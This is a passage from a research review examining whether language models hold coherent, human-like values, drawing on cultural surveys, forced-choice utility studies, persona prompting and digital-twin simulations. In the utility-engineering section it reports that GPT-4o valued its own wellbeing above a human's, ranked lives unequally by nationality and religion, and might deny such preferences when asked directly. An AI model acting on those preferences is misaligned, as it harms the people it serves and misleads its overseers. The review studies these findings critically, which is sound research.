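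One could test whether a model is outside human diversity by counting the respondents who are as far from the average as it is, or by comparing its distance from the most similar respondent with the same distance for people. The paper reports neither figure, but the human types give a rough indication. The rarest type includes about 10,000 respondents, and its centre is 0.691 from the global average. Six of the 22 listed models, including both versions of Claude, are closer to the average than that, so their distance alone is no reason to think that nobody shares their values. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than twice that far from the average, so it is more likely to have values that nobody shares.

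The human type closest to a model's profile gives a little information about how the profile combines its values, which distance alone doesn't show. For nine of the twelve closed models, the closest type is the rarest one, which Zhang and colleagues call the Dynamic Challenger. Six of those nine models are versions of GPT, so the nine results aren't all independent.

Dynamic Challengers score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. They are most common in South America and Eastern Europe, which doesn't fit easily with the finding that models resemble rich Western countries. Zhang and colleagues add that models' values correspond to those of a group with an extreme orientation towards power. But a model can be closer to this type than to the other four without sharing all its values. Power is not among the top three values of any of the twelve closed models they list, whereas stimulation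 is among the top three for eleven.

The scores for particular values may not be reliable. All five models that sorted the questions assigned the one about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, though benevolence would be a more natural choice under Schwartz's definitions. A model that rates friends as very important therefore scores higher on stimulation, which is meant to measure a desire for novelty and challenge.

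It is also unclear whether the paper scores models and people in the same way. It gives a separate formula for each, and only the one for models explicitly counts some questions negatively. The formulas might be equivalent if the people's scores already account for the direction of each question. If they don't, some of the distance between models and people comes from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers can check.

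### Which stage of training moves a model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' position both to post-training, which makes models into stable and controllable tools, and to pretraining, where a network that can't memorise all its text has to compress many perspectives into one. Premise 2 is about pretraining, so the second explanation would do more than the first to weaken the hope that pretraining captures human values.

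They compared 24 base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions that had been through instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. They give these distances only on the flattened map, so the figures are rough:

| Model | Base model's distance from the human centre | Distance after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.7 | 7.7 |
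| Llama 2-13B | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Mean of all 24 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Tuning moved 11 of the 24 models closer to the human centre and 13 further away. Half of the 18 Qwen models ended up further away in the figures from Zhang and colleagues, who nevertheless write that tuning moves Qwen models almost directly towards human values.

The base models were already off-centre before tuning. The four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 without instruction tuning, are between 3.1 and 4.8 units from the human centre, and GPT-5 is 3.9 units away. Post-training can move a model a long way, but it can't be the only reason models are off-centre.

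However, a base model's position might not reflect values at all. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers, and models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this out, the answers became close to random, whatever the model's size or training data.

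A model that chose at random among evenly spaced options would score about 0.5 on each of Zhang and colleagues' ten values. That score could be far from the human average even though the model had expressed no values. The model would also seem to resemble whichever group of people was most evenly divided. Random answering could easily explain GPT-2's position, so the evidence that pretraining alone gives models unusual values is weaker than the distances make it look.

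Using American opinion polls, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that base models were most like people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. Models trained with human feedback were more like liberal, educated and wealthy people, and less like the population as a whole, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, *AI Political Opinions Differ From Most Americans*.

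Random answers could also affect the result for base models here. But if the contrast between base models and commercial assistants is real, some of the assistants' skew comes from the people who rated or designed their replies rather than from the people who wrote the training text. Critics of pretraining would then need to show that the base model has the same skew before using the assistants' skew as evidence.

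### A nearest country that is still far away

The sociologists Julien Boelaert, Samuel Coavoux and their co-authors doubt that models lean towards any social group. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), they report that models' answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary little, but that the bias changes at random from one topic to the next, a pattern they call machine bias. In the abstract of an earlier version, which Veille Omega reposted in *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), they described the bias as "not easily related to any given social group" and attributed it to the nature of current models as well as their training data.

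This is compatible with the Western skew, because the country that matches a model best may still match it poorly. Qi and colleagues tested the two views against each other and found that rich and Western countries matched the model better than others did.

Suppose a survey has 262 questions, the number Atari and colleagues analysed. On each question, a model's answer differs from country W's average by a separate random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, while country E's average differs from W's by 0.3. The model will typically be √262, or about 16.2, away from W, more than three times the distance between W and E, which is 0.3 × 16.2, or about 4.9. Yet about 99 in 100 such models will be closer to W than to E, because the random errors add nearly the same amount to both distances and the small, consistent difference between the countries determines which is closer.

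Atari and colleagues describe GPT as closest to the WEIRD nations but also as an outlier among the 65 nations. It was close to the WEIRD nations on the two dimensions that best separate the nations, but it stood apart from all 65 on the third and fourth.

The American polls show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On the measure that Santurkar and colleagues used, 1 is a perfect match. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, scored 0.718 for similarity to Democrats and 0.679 for similarity to Republicans. It was closer to Democrats, but the gap between the two scores is much smaller than the gap between either score and 1.

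So the Western skew and machine bias can both be real. The skew describes which people a model resembles most, while machine bias describes how much it differs even from them. Machine bias matters more for premise 3, because a model whose closest match is the United States doesn't necessarily have an American's values. Calling it a Westerner implies a more definite identity than the surveys support. The surveys show that many models match no country well, but they don't yet show that the models match no individual person.

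Biases that vary at random between topics would also make it harder for a model to resemble an individual, because a person's views on different topics tend to be correlated. However, the models that Zhang and colleagues studied do not deviate at random. Eleven of the twelve closed models, which come from several developers, have stimulation among their top values. The two findings are compatible if models share many of the same errors, perhaps because they learn from similar text or because developers train them to adopt a similar manner.

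The advice that Jeripity Venkata collected is similarly uneven. All three models tended to tell users with family dilemmas that their careers mattered and that they were not obliged to stay in an unhappy marriage. But they advised a user who knew a better solution than the manager's to be cautious and deferential. So the daughter might hear that she can disobey her father and take the job, and then that she should think twice before disagreeing with her new boss. Many people would give her both pieces of advice, so even this combination isn't obviously nonhuman.

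## Whether a model's values hold together across wording, language and situation

Placing a model near the United States, or near some type of person, assumes that it would land in the same place if someone asked the questions differently. The stability test checks that assumption, and the structure test checks whether the model's values rise and fall together as people's do. Some researchers find that a model's apparent values depend on trivial details of the question, which would support the "incoherent" half of premise 3. Others instead find consistent values that almost nobody would accept, which would support the other half, that the values belong to nobody.

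### Changing the form of the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions, varying the format of each question but not its content. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and the models had to reply with either a number or the words of the option. Every model's answers changed with the format. The changes were often larger than the standard deviation of answers across 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

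A study that places a model near one country using a single format might have placed it near another country using a different format. This matters less for whether a model resembles a person. If country explains 10% of the variance in such answers, individuals' answers have a standard deviation of about 0.36, and a shift of 0.114 is only about a third of that.

Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs with opposite cultural leanings, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 600 of these pairs. Rating letters side by side instead of separately changed the results by at most 0.17 on the study's measure. Asking for reasons first changed them by up to 0.77, and asking the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed them by up to 0.37. The researchers chose these roles because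 they thought the roles should not affect anyone's view of a letter. That is debatable, since a coach wants the applicant to get the job and a manager wants a good employee. Giving reasons isn't a trivial change either, so some of this instability may be sensible.

In another test, they sorted 65 countries into groups using six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from only one or two of the dimensions. This worked little better than chance, both for the models' portrayals of the countries and for the human survey data. So a model whose position on one cultural dimension fails to predict its position on the others resembles a real country in that respect.

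### Choices that fit a single scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. They then had 23 models choose between pairs by answering "A" or "B". In this research, "prefers" means only "chooses more often". Each pair appeared in both orders, so that a tendency to answer "A" would count as indifference.

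They then looked for one scale that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If taking the job has an average utility of 1, staying at home has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the job 84% of the time. A fitting procedure finds the numbers that best match the recorded choices, and the researchers check whether those numbers also predict choices that played no part in the fitting. If a model's preferences ran in circles, no set of numbers would predict them well.

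The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with a quarter if choices were random. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a large model's internal state with some accuracy, so the scale is probably more than a summary of the answers. Larger models' scales resembled one another more closely, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping pretraining data. If so, pretraining does produce a composite, but a coherent one. Similar post-training could also explain the resemblance, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

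The content of the scale was the disturbing part. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Two groups count as equivalent if they have the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christians for one atheist. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It is hard to think of a community with all these priorities, though plenty of people favour their compatriots or fellow believers. GPT-4o therefore seems to fit premise 3, which describes a coherent value system that nobody holds.

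### What the exchange rates measure

A ratio of ten to one can come from a mild tendency rather than a firm conviction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 0.2 for two countries, that their values of b differ by 0.46, and that the square root in the choice formula equals 1. Offered equal numbers of lives, the model chooses the favoured country 68% of the time. It becomes indifferent when the other country has e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten, times as many lives. But by the same formula, the model would choose ten lives over one life in the same country only 68% of the time. The large ratio comes as much from the model's weak response to numbers as from its bias between countries.

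The wording of the question also makes the answers harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues presented the two options as "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model would prefer. News that people in Pakistan have survived a terminal illness might imply that good medicine is reaching poorer countries. Someone could prefer that news without thinking a Pakistani life is worth more than an American one.

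Khan and colleagues objected that the models had no way to decline to choose. They gave GPT-4o the same 11 countries in every possible pair, with a five-point scale whose midpoint was "No preference", and it chose the midpoint every time. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is unbiased. A person might sincerely say that all lives are equal and still favour some nationalities when forced to choose, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Post-training could also have taught it to give the approved answer. But most real decisions about lives allow some form of equal treatment, such as a lottery, and a model that takes this option whenever it exists is hardly acting on a ten-to-one exchange rate. The forced choices are decent evidence that the model leans towards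 some nationalities, but poor evidence that it has a settled view about what lives are worth.

### Later tests of the scale

A scale can fit a fixed list of outcomes without extending sensibly to new ones. If a model prefers the daughter's job offer to a holiday, it should prefer a better job offer to the same holiday at least as often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning 100 of the original outcomes into seven-rung ladders, each running from a much worse version of the outcome to a much better one. They compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often the win rate rose or stayed the same at every step up the ladder.

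| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, so consistency didn't simply grow with size. Reasoning before answering helped more than size did. But the test is strict, because a ladder fails if it dips even slightly at any step. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a score of 74.3% would mean that about 95% of steps went the right way, and a score of 25.3% would mean that about 80% did. The models' answers are far from random, but they are less orderly than a good fit to one scale suggests.

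A model's preferences also depend partly on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices among 50 outcomes in six categories, including human lives, money, animals and the future of AI. The models chose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any task. The overall order was almost the same in every setting, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

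Both figures can be true because the categories differ widely in utility. Almost any ranking puts saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. Suppose nine tenths of the variance in utility is between categories and stays the same in every setting. Then two settings will correlate at 0.96 even if the correlation within categories is only 0.6. Trhlik and colleagues found correlations above 0.6 within most categories, but for human lives in different regions, one model's rankings in its two least similar settings correlated at only 0.42. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

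The high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found across phrasings and labels may have the same explanation, since their list of items ranged from kayaks to asteroids. Consistent answers about asteroids don't show that a model would also answer consistently about the daughter.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes changed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair. They define an exchange rate as one outcome's utility divided by another's, which can change enormously when the second utility is close to zero. This ratio isn't the number of lives that Mazeika's curves would give, so the factor shows that the scale changes but doesn't measure how much the value placed on a life changes.

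In a related experiment on 15 countries, the same researchers had models choose between countries on questions such as which had better vibes or a more interesting culture. For the model they examined most closely, changing the writing task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. All five models leaned more towards poorer countries when writing a video script and more towards richer ones when given only the question, with no writing task. This looks like conditioning, in which the task is a clue to who is writing, and different writers have different sympathies. Answers to the bare question had their own formal, heavily hedged style, which is more like that of a particular writer than an average of the other settings.

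Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. A human ghostwriter would also express different opinions in a Reddit post and a school essay. Broad profiles seem steadier than single choices. Many models' profiles varied little across the 625 backgrounds that Zhang and colleagues used, perhaps because combining 242 questions in each profile cancels out many of the reversals seen in single comparisons.

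A value system should also affect behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, and the fitted scales predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then asked each model to write an entry for a competition, such as an essay or a grant abstract. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry would fund chose the one written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

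The models could have written better entries, since those they wrote when urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Their entries for harmful causes were worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries from a prompt that named no cause. So an outcome can affect the quality of a model's work, but where the model ranked that outcome didn't. This doesn't prove that models lack values, since many conscientious people would write equally well for a charity they rank low. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. A model's ranking seems to predict its choices better than its effort.

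### One questionnaire, many respondents

Early studies often gave a model a single questionnaire, as if it were one person. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, argued against treating models as individuals. They showed that changing the context could alter the values a model expressed, even when nobody had asked for different values. They called these changes unexpected perspective shifts. They proposed thinking of a model as many perspectives at once, with a prompt bringing out one of them. This resembles the mixture described earlier, but it was a metaphor, not a measured distribution.

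Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) took up this idea in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, testing whether models' values are structured like people's. They gave six models a 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, 300 times for each kind of prompt and at two temperatures, with all 57 questions in the same conversation. From the answers they calculated how the 19 values in the refined theory correlate, plotted the values as points on a plane, and measured their distance from the circle that answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups produce, with zero meaning a perfect match.

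| What the prompt added | Range of misfit | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 | 0.69 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 | 0.42 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 | 0.38 |
| A short character sketch | 0.22–0.58 | 0.35 |
| One value to emphasise | 0.10–0.23 | 0.14 |

With the plain prompt, models either gave almost the same answers every time or answered differently on questions about the same value. When the prompt assigned the model one value, such as obeying all rules and laws, its scores for neighbouring values on the circle went up and its scores for opposite ones went down, roughly following a sine wave. So the models had learned which values go together, but they didn't use that knowledge with the plain prompt.

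The best result should count for less because Rozen and colleagues took their 19 starting values from the same theory that predicts the circle. If a researcher creates respondents at every point of a circle, and the model raises the values next to each starting point, the responses will form a circle. Real people produce one without such prompting. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Prompts that used names or hobbies contain fewer hints of the theory, and they usually did better than the plain prompt, though not for every model.

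The plain prompt's poor result is unexpected under the theory of mixtures. Asking questions in separate conversations mixes different writers' answers, but here each questionnaire was kept in one conversation, so an ideal predictor would have settled on one writer for each. Three hundred questionnaires at a reasonable temperature would then have looked like 300 different people. They didn't, which suggests that the conversation also has to contain something that identifies the person. Post-training is a plausible reason, since it trains a model to answer as the same Assistant whoever the user is. If nearly all the respondents are that Assistant, their answers vary little and the correlations between values are mostly noise, so a failed structure test doesn't mean that pretraining lost the structure.

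### Asking in another language

If a model kept each culture's writing separate, a question in Korean or Arabic should bring out the values of people who write in that language. Changing the language of a question is a natural way to test this, because language is a much stronger clue to a writer's culture than a surname is.

Mazeika and colleagues translated their choices between outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They report that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked the outcomes much as they had in English, which they interpret as robustness. The result also suggests that these models don't contain distinct cultures that emerge in different languages, although high correlations are easy to get when the outcomes range so widely.

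Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, chose questions on which cultures disagree more. They used survey items about whether acts such as divorce, abortion, tax evasion and political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o-mini answered each item ten times in every language used in the surveys, and the researchers averaged the answers. Where a country's interviews were in several languages, they weighted the model's answers accordingly.

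The answers differed by language, but related languages didn't reliably produce similar answers. More importantly, the differences between countries in the model's answers didn't match those in the survey. WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were closer together than in the survey, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger. Vicario and colleagues call this selective moral homogenisation.

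Part of this result follows from the test's design. The model has one set of answers per language, so its Spanish answers are the same for Spain and Mexico, whatever people in each country think. Even a model that had learned both countries' values perfectly would fail this test unless the prompt named the country.

The pattern also varied by subject:

- On bribery, fare-dodging and cheating on taxes, the model condemned nearly everything in every language, more severely than most populations do.
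- On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers varied less than countries do and stayed near the WEIRD range. (The paper contradicts itself about the direction in which the model differs from other countries, so only the narrowing is safe to use.)
- On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do.

The model's severity about bribery would fit a composite of majority views, since most people probably answer that bribery is "never justifiable". But post-training an assistant to disapprove of crime would have the same result.

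*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also found that models portrayed different countries as close together and near the middle of almost all six cultural dimensions, unlike in the survey data. Prompting in a country's language usually made its portrayal more accurate.

Changing the language therefore shifts the mixture's weights a little, in the direction the mixture theory predicts, but it doesn't make the model answer as that language's speakers would. The model might learn a concept such as divorce once, mostly from English text, and attach other languages' words to it, which would be pooling during pretraining. Alternatively, the base model might keep the cultures apart while post-training teaches the Assistant to give much the same answer in every language. These experiments all used assistants, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more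 informative to give a base model the survey as a passage to continue in each language.

### How steady people are

Human answers can also depend on wording. In a 1941 experiment by the pollster Donald Rugg, 62% of one group of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but 46% of a similar group said that it should forbid them. On a scale from 0 to 1, that shift is 0.16, larger than the 0.114 that Khan and colleagues used as their benchmark. But Rugg's example is famous because the shift is large, while the models' shifts are averages over many questions.

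The effect can be even larger when lives are at stake. In a 1981 report, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would certainly save 200 of them, 72% of respondents chose it. When another group was told that 400 would die under the same programme, 22% chose it. A model whose ranking of lives changed this much between two wordings would look incoherent.

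Those experiments compared different groups of people. Among studies that retested the same people, the closest match to the forced-choice studies is by Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants changed their answers on controversial pairs around 10–18% of the time. In the country comparisons by Trhlik and colleagues, models changed about 20% of their choices when the two options swapped places. These figures are roughly similar, although the questions differ too much for a precise comparison and swapping the options should matter less than the passing of several days.

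By this standard, much of the models' instability is ordinary. A person who reverses a close decision about a kidney can still have values, and so can a model that wavers about which country has better vibes. The failures on Ajayi's ladders are harder to excuse, because few people would want the better version of something less than the worse one, at least if they noticed that it was better. Some of the models' other changes have no obvious human counterpart. People don't usually become more sympathetic to poorer countries because they are drafting a video script, but perhaps they would if they had to write it in someone else's voice. Volunteers could do the ladders and the four writing tasks under the same conditions as the models, and their results would be a fairer standard than perfect consistency.

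## Drawing one culture, one person or one character out of the model

Because the model mixes many people's values, the right context should bring out those of Jordanians, or of people like the daughter's grandmother, even if the model's answers are strange without that context. Researchers have tried this with countries and individuals. Post-training is a third case, because it draws out one character, the Assistant, and presents it to every user.

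### Naming a country

The simplest method is to name a country in the prompt. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this on four models with 101 questions from Wave 7 of the WVS, covering 13 countries and using the languages of the original interviews. One prompt contained only the translated question. In the others, the user mentioned coming from the country, asked the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

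The researchers measured the gap between each answer and the country's survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked in English without naming a country, the gaps averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap. A negative number means the gap grew.

| Model | Translation only | User's country | Answer as someone from there | Predict someone from there |
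|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the best of these gains looks small, partly because of how it was measured. Each prompt produced one answer, while a country's answers are spread over several options. If 70% of Jordanians say yes to a question and 30% say no, the best single answer is still 0.3 away from the country's answers. This unavoidable distance could be a large share of the remaining gap.

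More worryingly, much of the change in GPT-5.4's answers didn't bring them closer to the survey. Its predictions differed from its plain English answers by 0.261 on average but were only 0.073 closer to the survey.

The prompts worked best for countries that differ from the English-speaking world in several ways at once, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They helped little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for those three were worse than its plain English answers. Predictions about religion improved most in all four models. Predictions about trust in institutions improved least, and GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated the trust that Indians report and failed to predict the high trust that people report in China. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve a coarse but useful outline of a culture. A model with such an outline would correctly predict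 that a typical Jordanian father is religious, but might be wrong about whether he trusts the courts.

### How models represent countries

When a model gives a wrong answer about a country's values, it may never have learned them, or it may have learned them and not used them. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models to try to tell these two cases apart. They collected 9,261 everyday situations from published descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one situation, a guest hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party. In Indonesia, the host should put it aside and open it later.

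For each country, the researchers averaged the model's internal state (the numbers the network computes) as it began to answer, then measured the distances between the countries' averages. For the 43 of these countries that the WVS covers, these distances correlated with the distances between survey answers at 0.34 in Llama 3.1, 0.28 in Gemma 3 and 0.52 in Qwen 3.5, the largest of the three models.

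So the models distinguish between countries in a way that is somewhat related to the countries' values. But a correlation of 0.28 is weak, and even 0.52 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Each country's average came from situations written for that country, so the distances may partly reflect subject matter. Countries with similar values also tend to share a religion or a region, and a model could learn those similarities without learning anything about values.

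The same measurements show that the models lean toward English-speaking countries when a prompt names no country. In all three models, naming the United States changed the internal state less than naming any other country did. When the prompt named no country, the models' free-text advice matched the local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country narrowed that difference to between 7 and 9 points.

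Adding one false sentence to the prompt could undo most of this. When the prompt named Indonesia but added that people there open gifts at once, the models usually gave advice that matched the false claim. Across all countries, such sentences cut the share of advice that followed the real custom from 58% to 18% in Llama, from 63% to 16% in Gemma, and from 75% to 43% in Qwen. Arif and colleagues then blocked the false sentence inside the network while leaving it in the prompt. In a smaller sample, this raised Llama's share from 18% back to 58%, almost exactly its score without the false sentence, which shows that the sentence had overridden knowledge the model still had.

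A good text predictor might well behave like this, because a document that begins by saying Indonesians open gifts at once will probably continue on that basis. An Indonesian would say that the document was wrong. The right context can make these models answer like members of a culture, but their answers also follow a context that misdescribes that culture.

### Retraining a model on one population

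Developers can also train the model further. Arif and colleagues trained their three models on correct answers, including many given despite a false statement. When given such statements, the models then followed the real custom 85–93% of the time, even for countries absent from the extra training, but they became slightly less likely to accept true statements. The training taught them when to rely on what they had already learned, a more general skill than knowing one country's customs.

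Training on a particular population has had more mixed results. Tao and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt improved the match for 71–81% of countries in later versions of GPT. But Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) point out in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that prompts leave the model's internal representations unchanged. They compared three smaller models from the United States, Poland and China with WVS respondents in those countries, divided into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They then trained each model on the five groups it portrayed worst.

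The Polish model improved most, with its overall error falling by 16.8% and its portrayal of all five groups getting better. But the groups it portrayed worst changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people after training. In an ideal mixture, training on one population wouldn't worsen the model's portrayal of another, because the context would determine which one is relevant. This model evidently uses some of the same internal mechanisms for different populations. Keeping a separate set of adjustments for each population would avoid the problem, but it would require maintaining several slightly different models.

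*Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) trains demographic profiles into a model's parameters instead of describing them in the prompt. In the two WVS questions it uses as examples, on competition and on satisfaction with the political system, the method's predictions were spread across the options much as people's answers are, while several rival methods concentrated theirs on a few. The paper presents this comparison as qualitative evidence.

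A locally built model doesn't necessarily reflect local values. The Chinese model that Czolgowski and Iyasele tested was worse at portraying Chinese people than any model was at portraying people from any other country. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a small model built for Arabic. Asking it to predict Arab respondents' answers made it less accurate, while the same prompt helped all four large models. Because Jais is much smaller than those models, its failure is little evidence of how much a large model could gain from a population's text.

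### From a type to a person

Getting a model to express a country's values doesn't make it express a particular person's, because most variation in values is between people in the same country. Adding more labels, such as age, sex and politics, helps less than one might expect. In a study by Hu and Collier, reviewed by Czolgowski and Iyasele, such labels explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks.

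Models behave as if the labels explained far more than they do. In American survey data, political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but they account for 60–69% among the simulated respondents that *When Synthetic Users Fail* examines. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for one of the simulations. A model told only that the daughter's father is a sixty-year-old conservative would give him nearly every opinion that sixty-year-old conservatives are known for.

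A model needs information about a person to imitate that individual rather than a type. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. They then gave a model each transcript and had it imitate that person. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart. The first version of the study reported that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

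A revised version repeats the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds comparisons that make the results easier to judge.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
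| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the measure that produced the 85%, the best of these simulations scores 92%, but always giving the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about the person. A fairer summary is that the interview and survey answers together close two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, while demographic details alone close almost none of it.

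The gain doesn't require a language model. A standard statistical method that learned from other participants' answers got 72.6% right using only demographic details and survey answers, so much of the success could come from ordinary correlations between attitudes. But the language model did as well without having seen how other participants answered the question, which suggests it had learned those correlations in training.

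The simulated people's attitudes also correlate too strongly with one another. The average correlation between pairs of attitudes is 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 in simulations from demographic details, and 0.21 in the best simulations. The simulated attitudes are also too closely tied to political ideology. Converse found that ordinary Americans' opinions were only loosely connected. The simulations are more like the politicians he studied than the voters, although less so when they are based on an interview.

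In games where people chose how much real money to share or whether to cooperate for it, the interviews didn't help. The best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour under different incentives. That is a serious gap if the aim is to recover someone's value system.

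### The average and the departure from it

A person's answer to a question consists of the average answer plus that person's departure from it. A program can look impressive by getting only the average right.

Suppose people's average answers to three questions are 6, 4 and 2 on a seven-point scale, and the daughter answers 5, 5 and 2. A program that predicts the average answers for everybody misses hers by only two thirds of a point on average, and its predictions correlate with her answers at 0.87. But it would predict the same answers for her father. To test whether a program captures anything specific to her, we have to take a single question and check whether the program places her correctly among other people.

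*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", which are language models given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the response scale. Correlation is between the twins' answers and the people's, calculated across people for each outcome separately.

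| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding five hundred answers to fourteen demographic details barely improved the model's accuracy but did improve the correlation, though 0.197 is still low. To show how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't, Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only demographic details, the model might predict 3 for both. Given the full record, it might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses each rating by one point.

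The twins were also closer to the answers the model gave with no particular person to copy (a difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the people they were supposed to copy (0.252). This wouldn't happen in a mixture where the evidence had settled who the writer was, because the starting weights would then have little effect. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) studies the same problem by comparing language models with a predictor that uses only each question's average. It includes outcomes for which a model gave every simulated person the same response.

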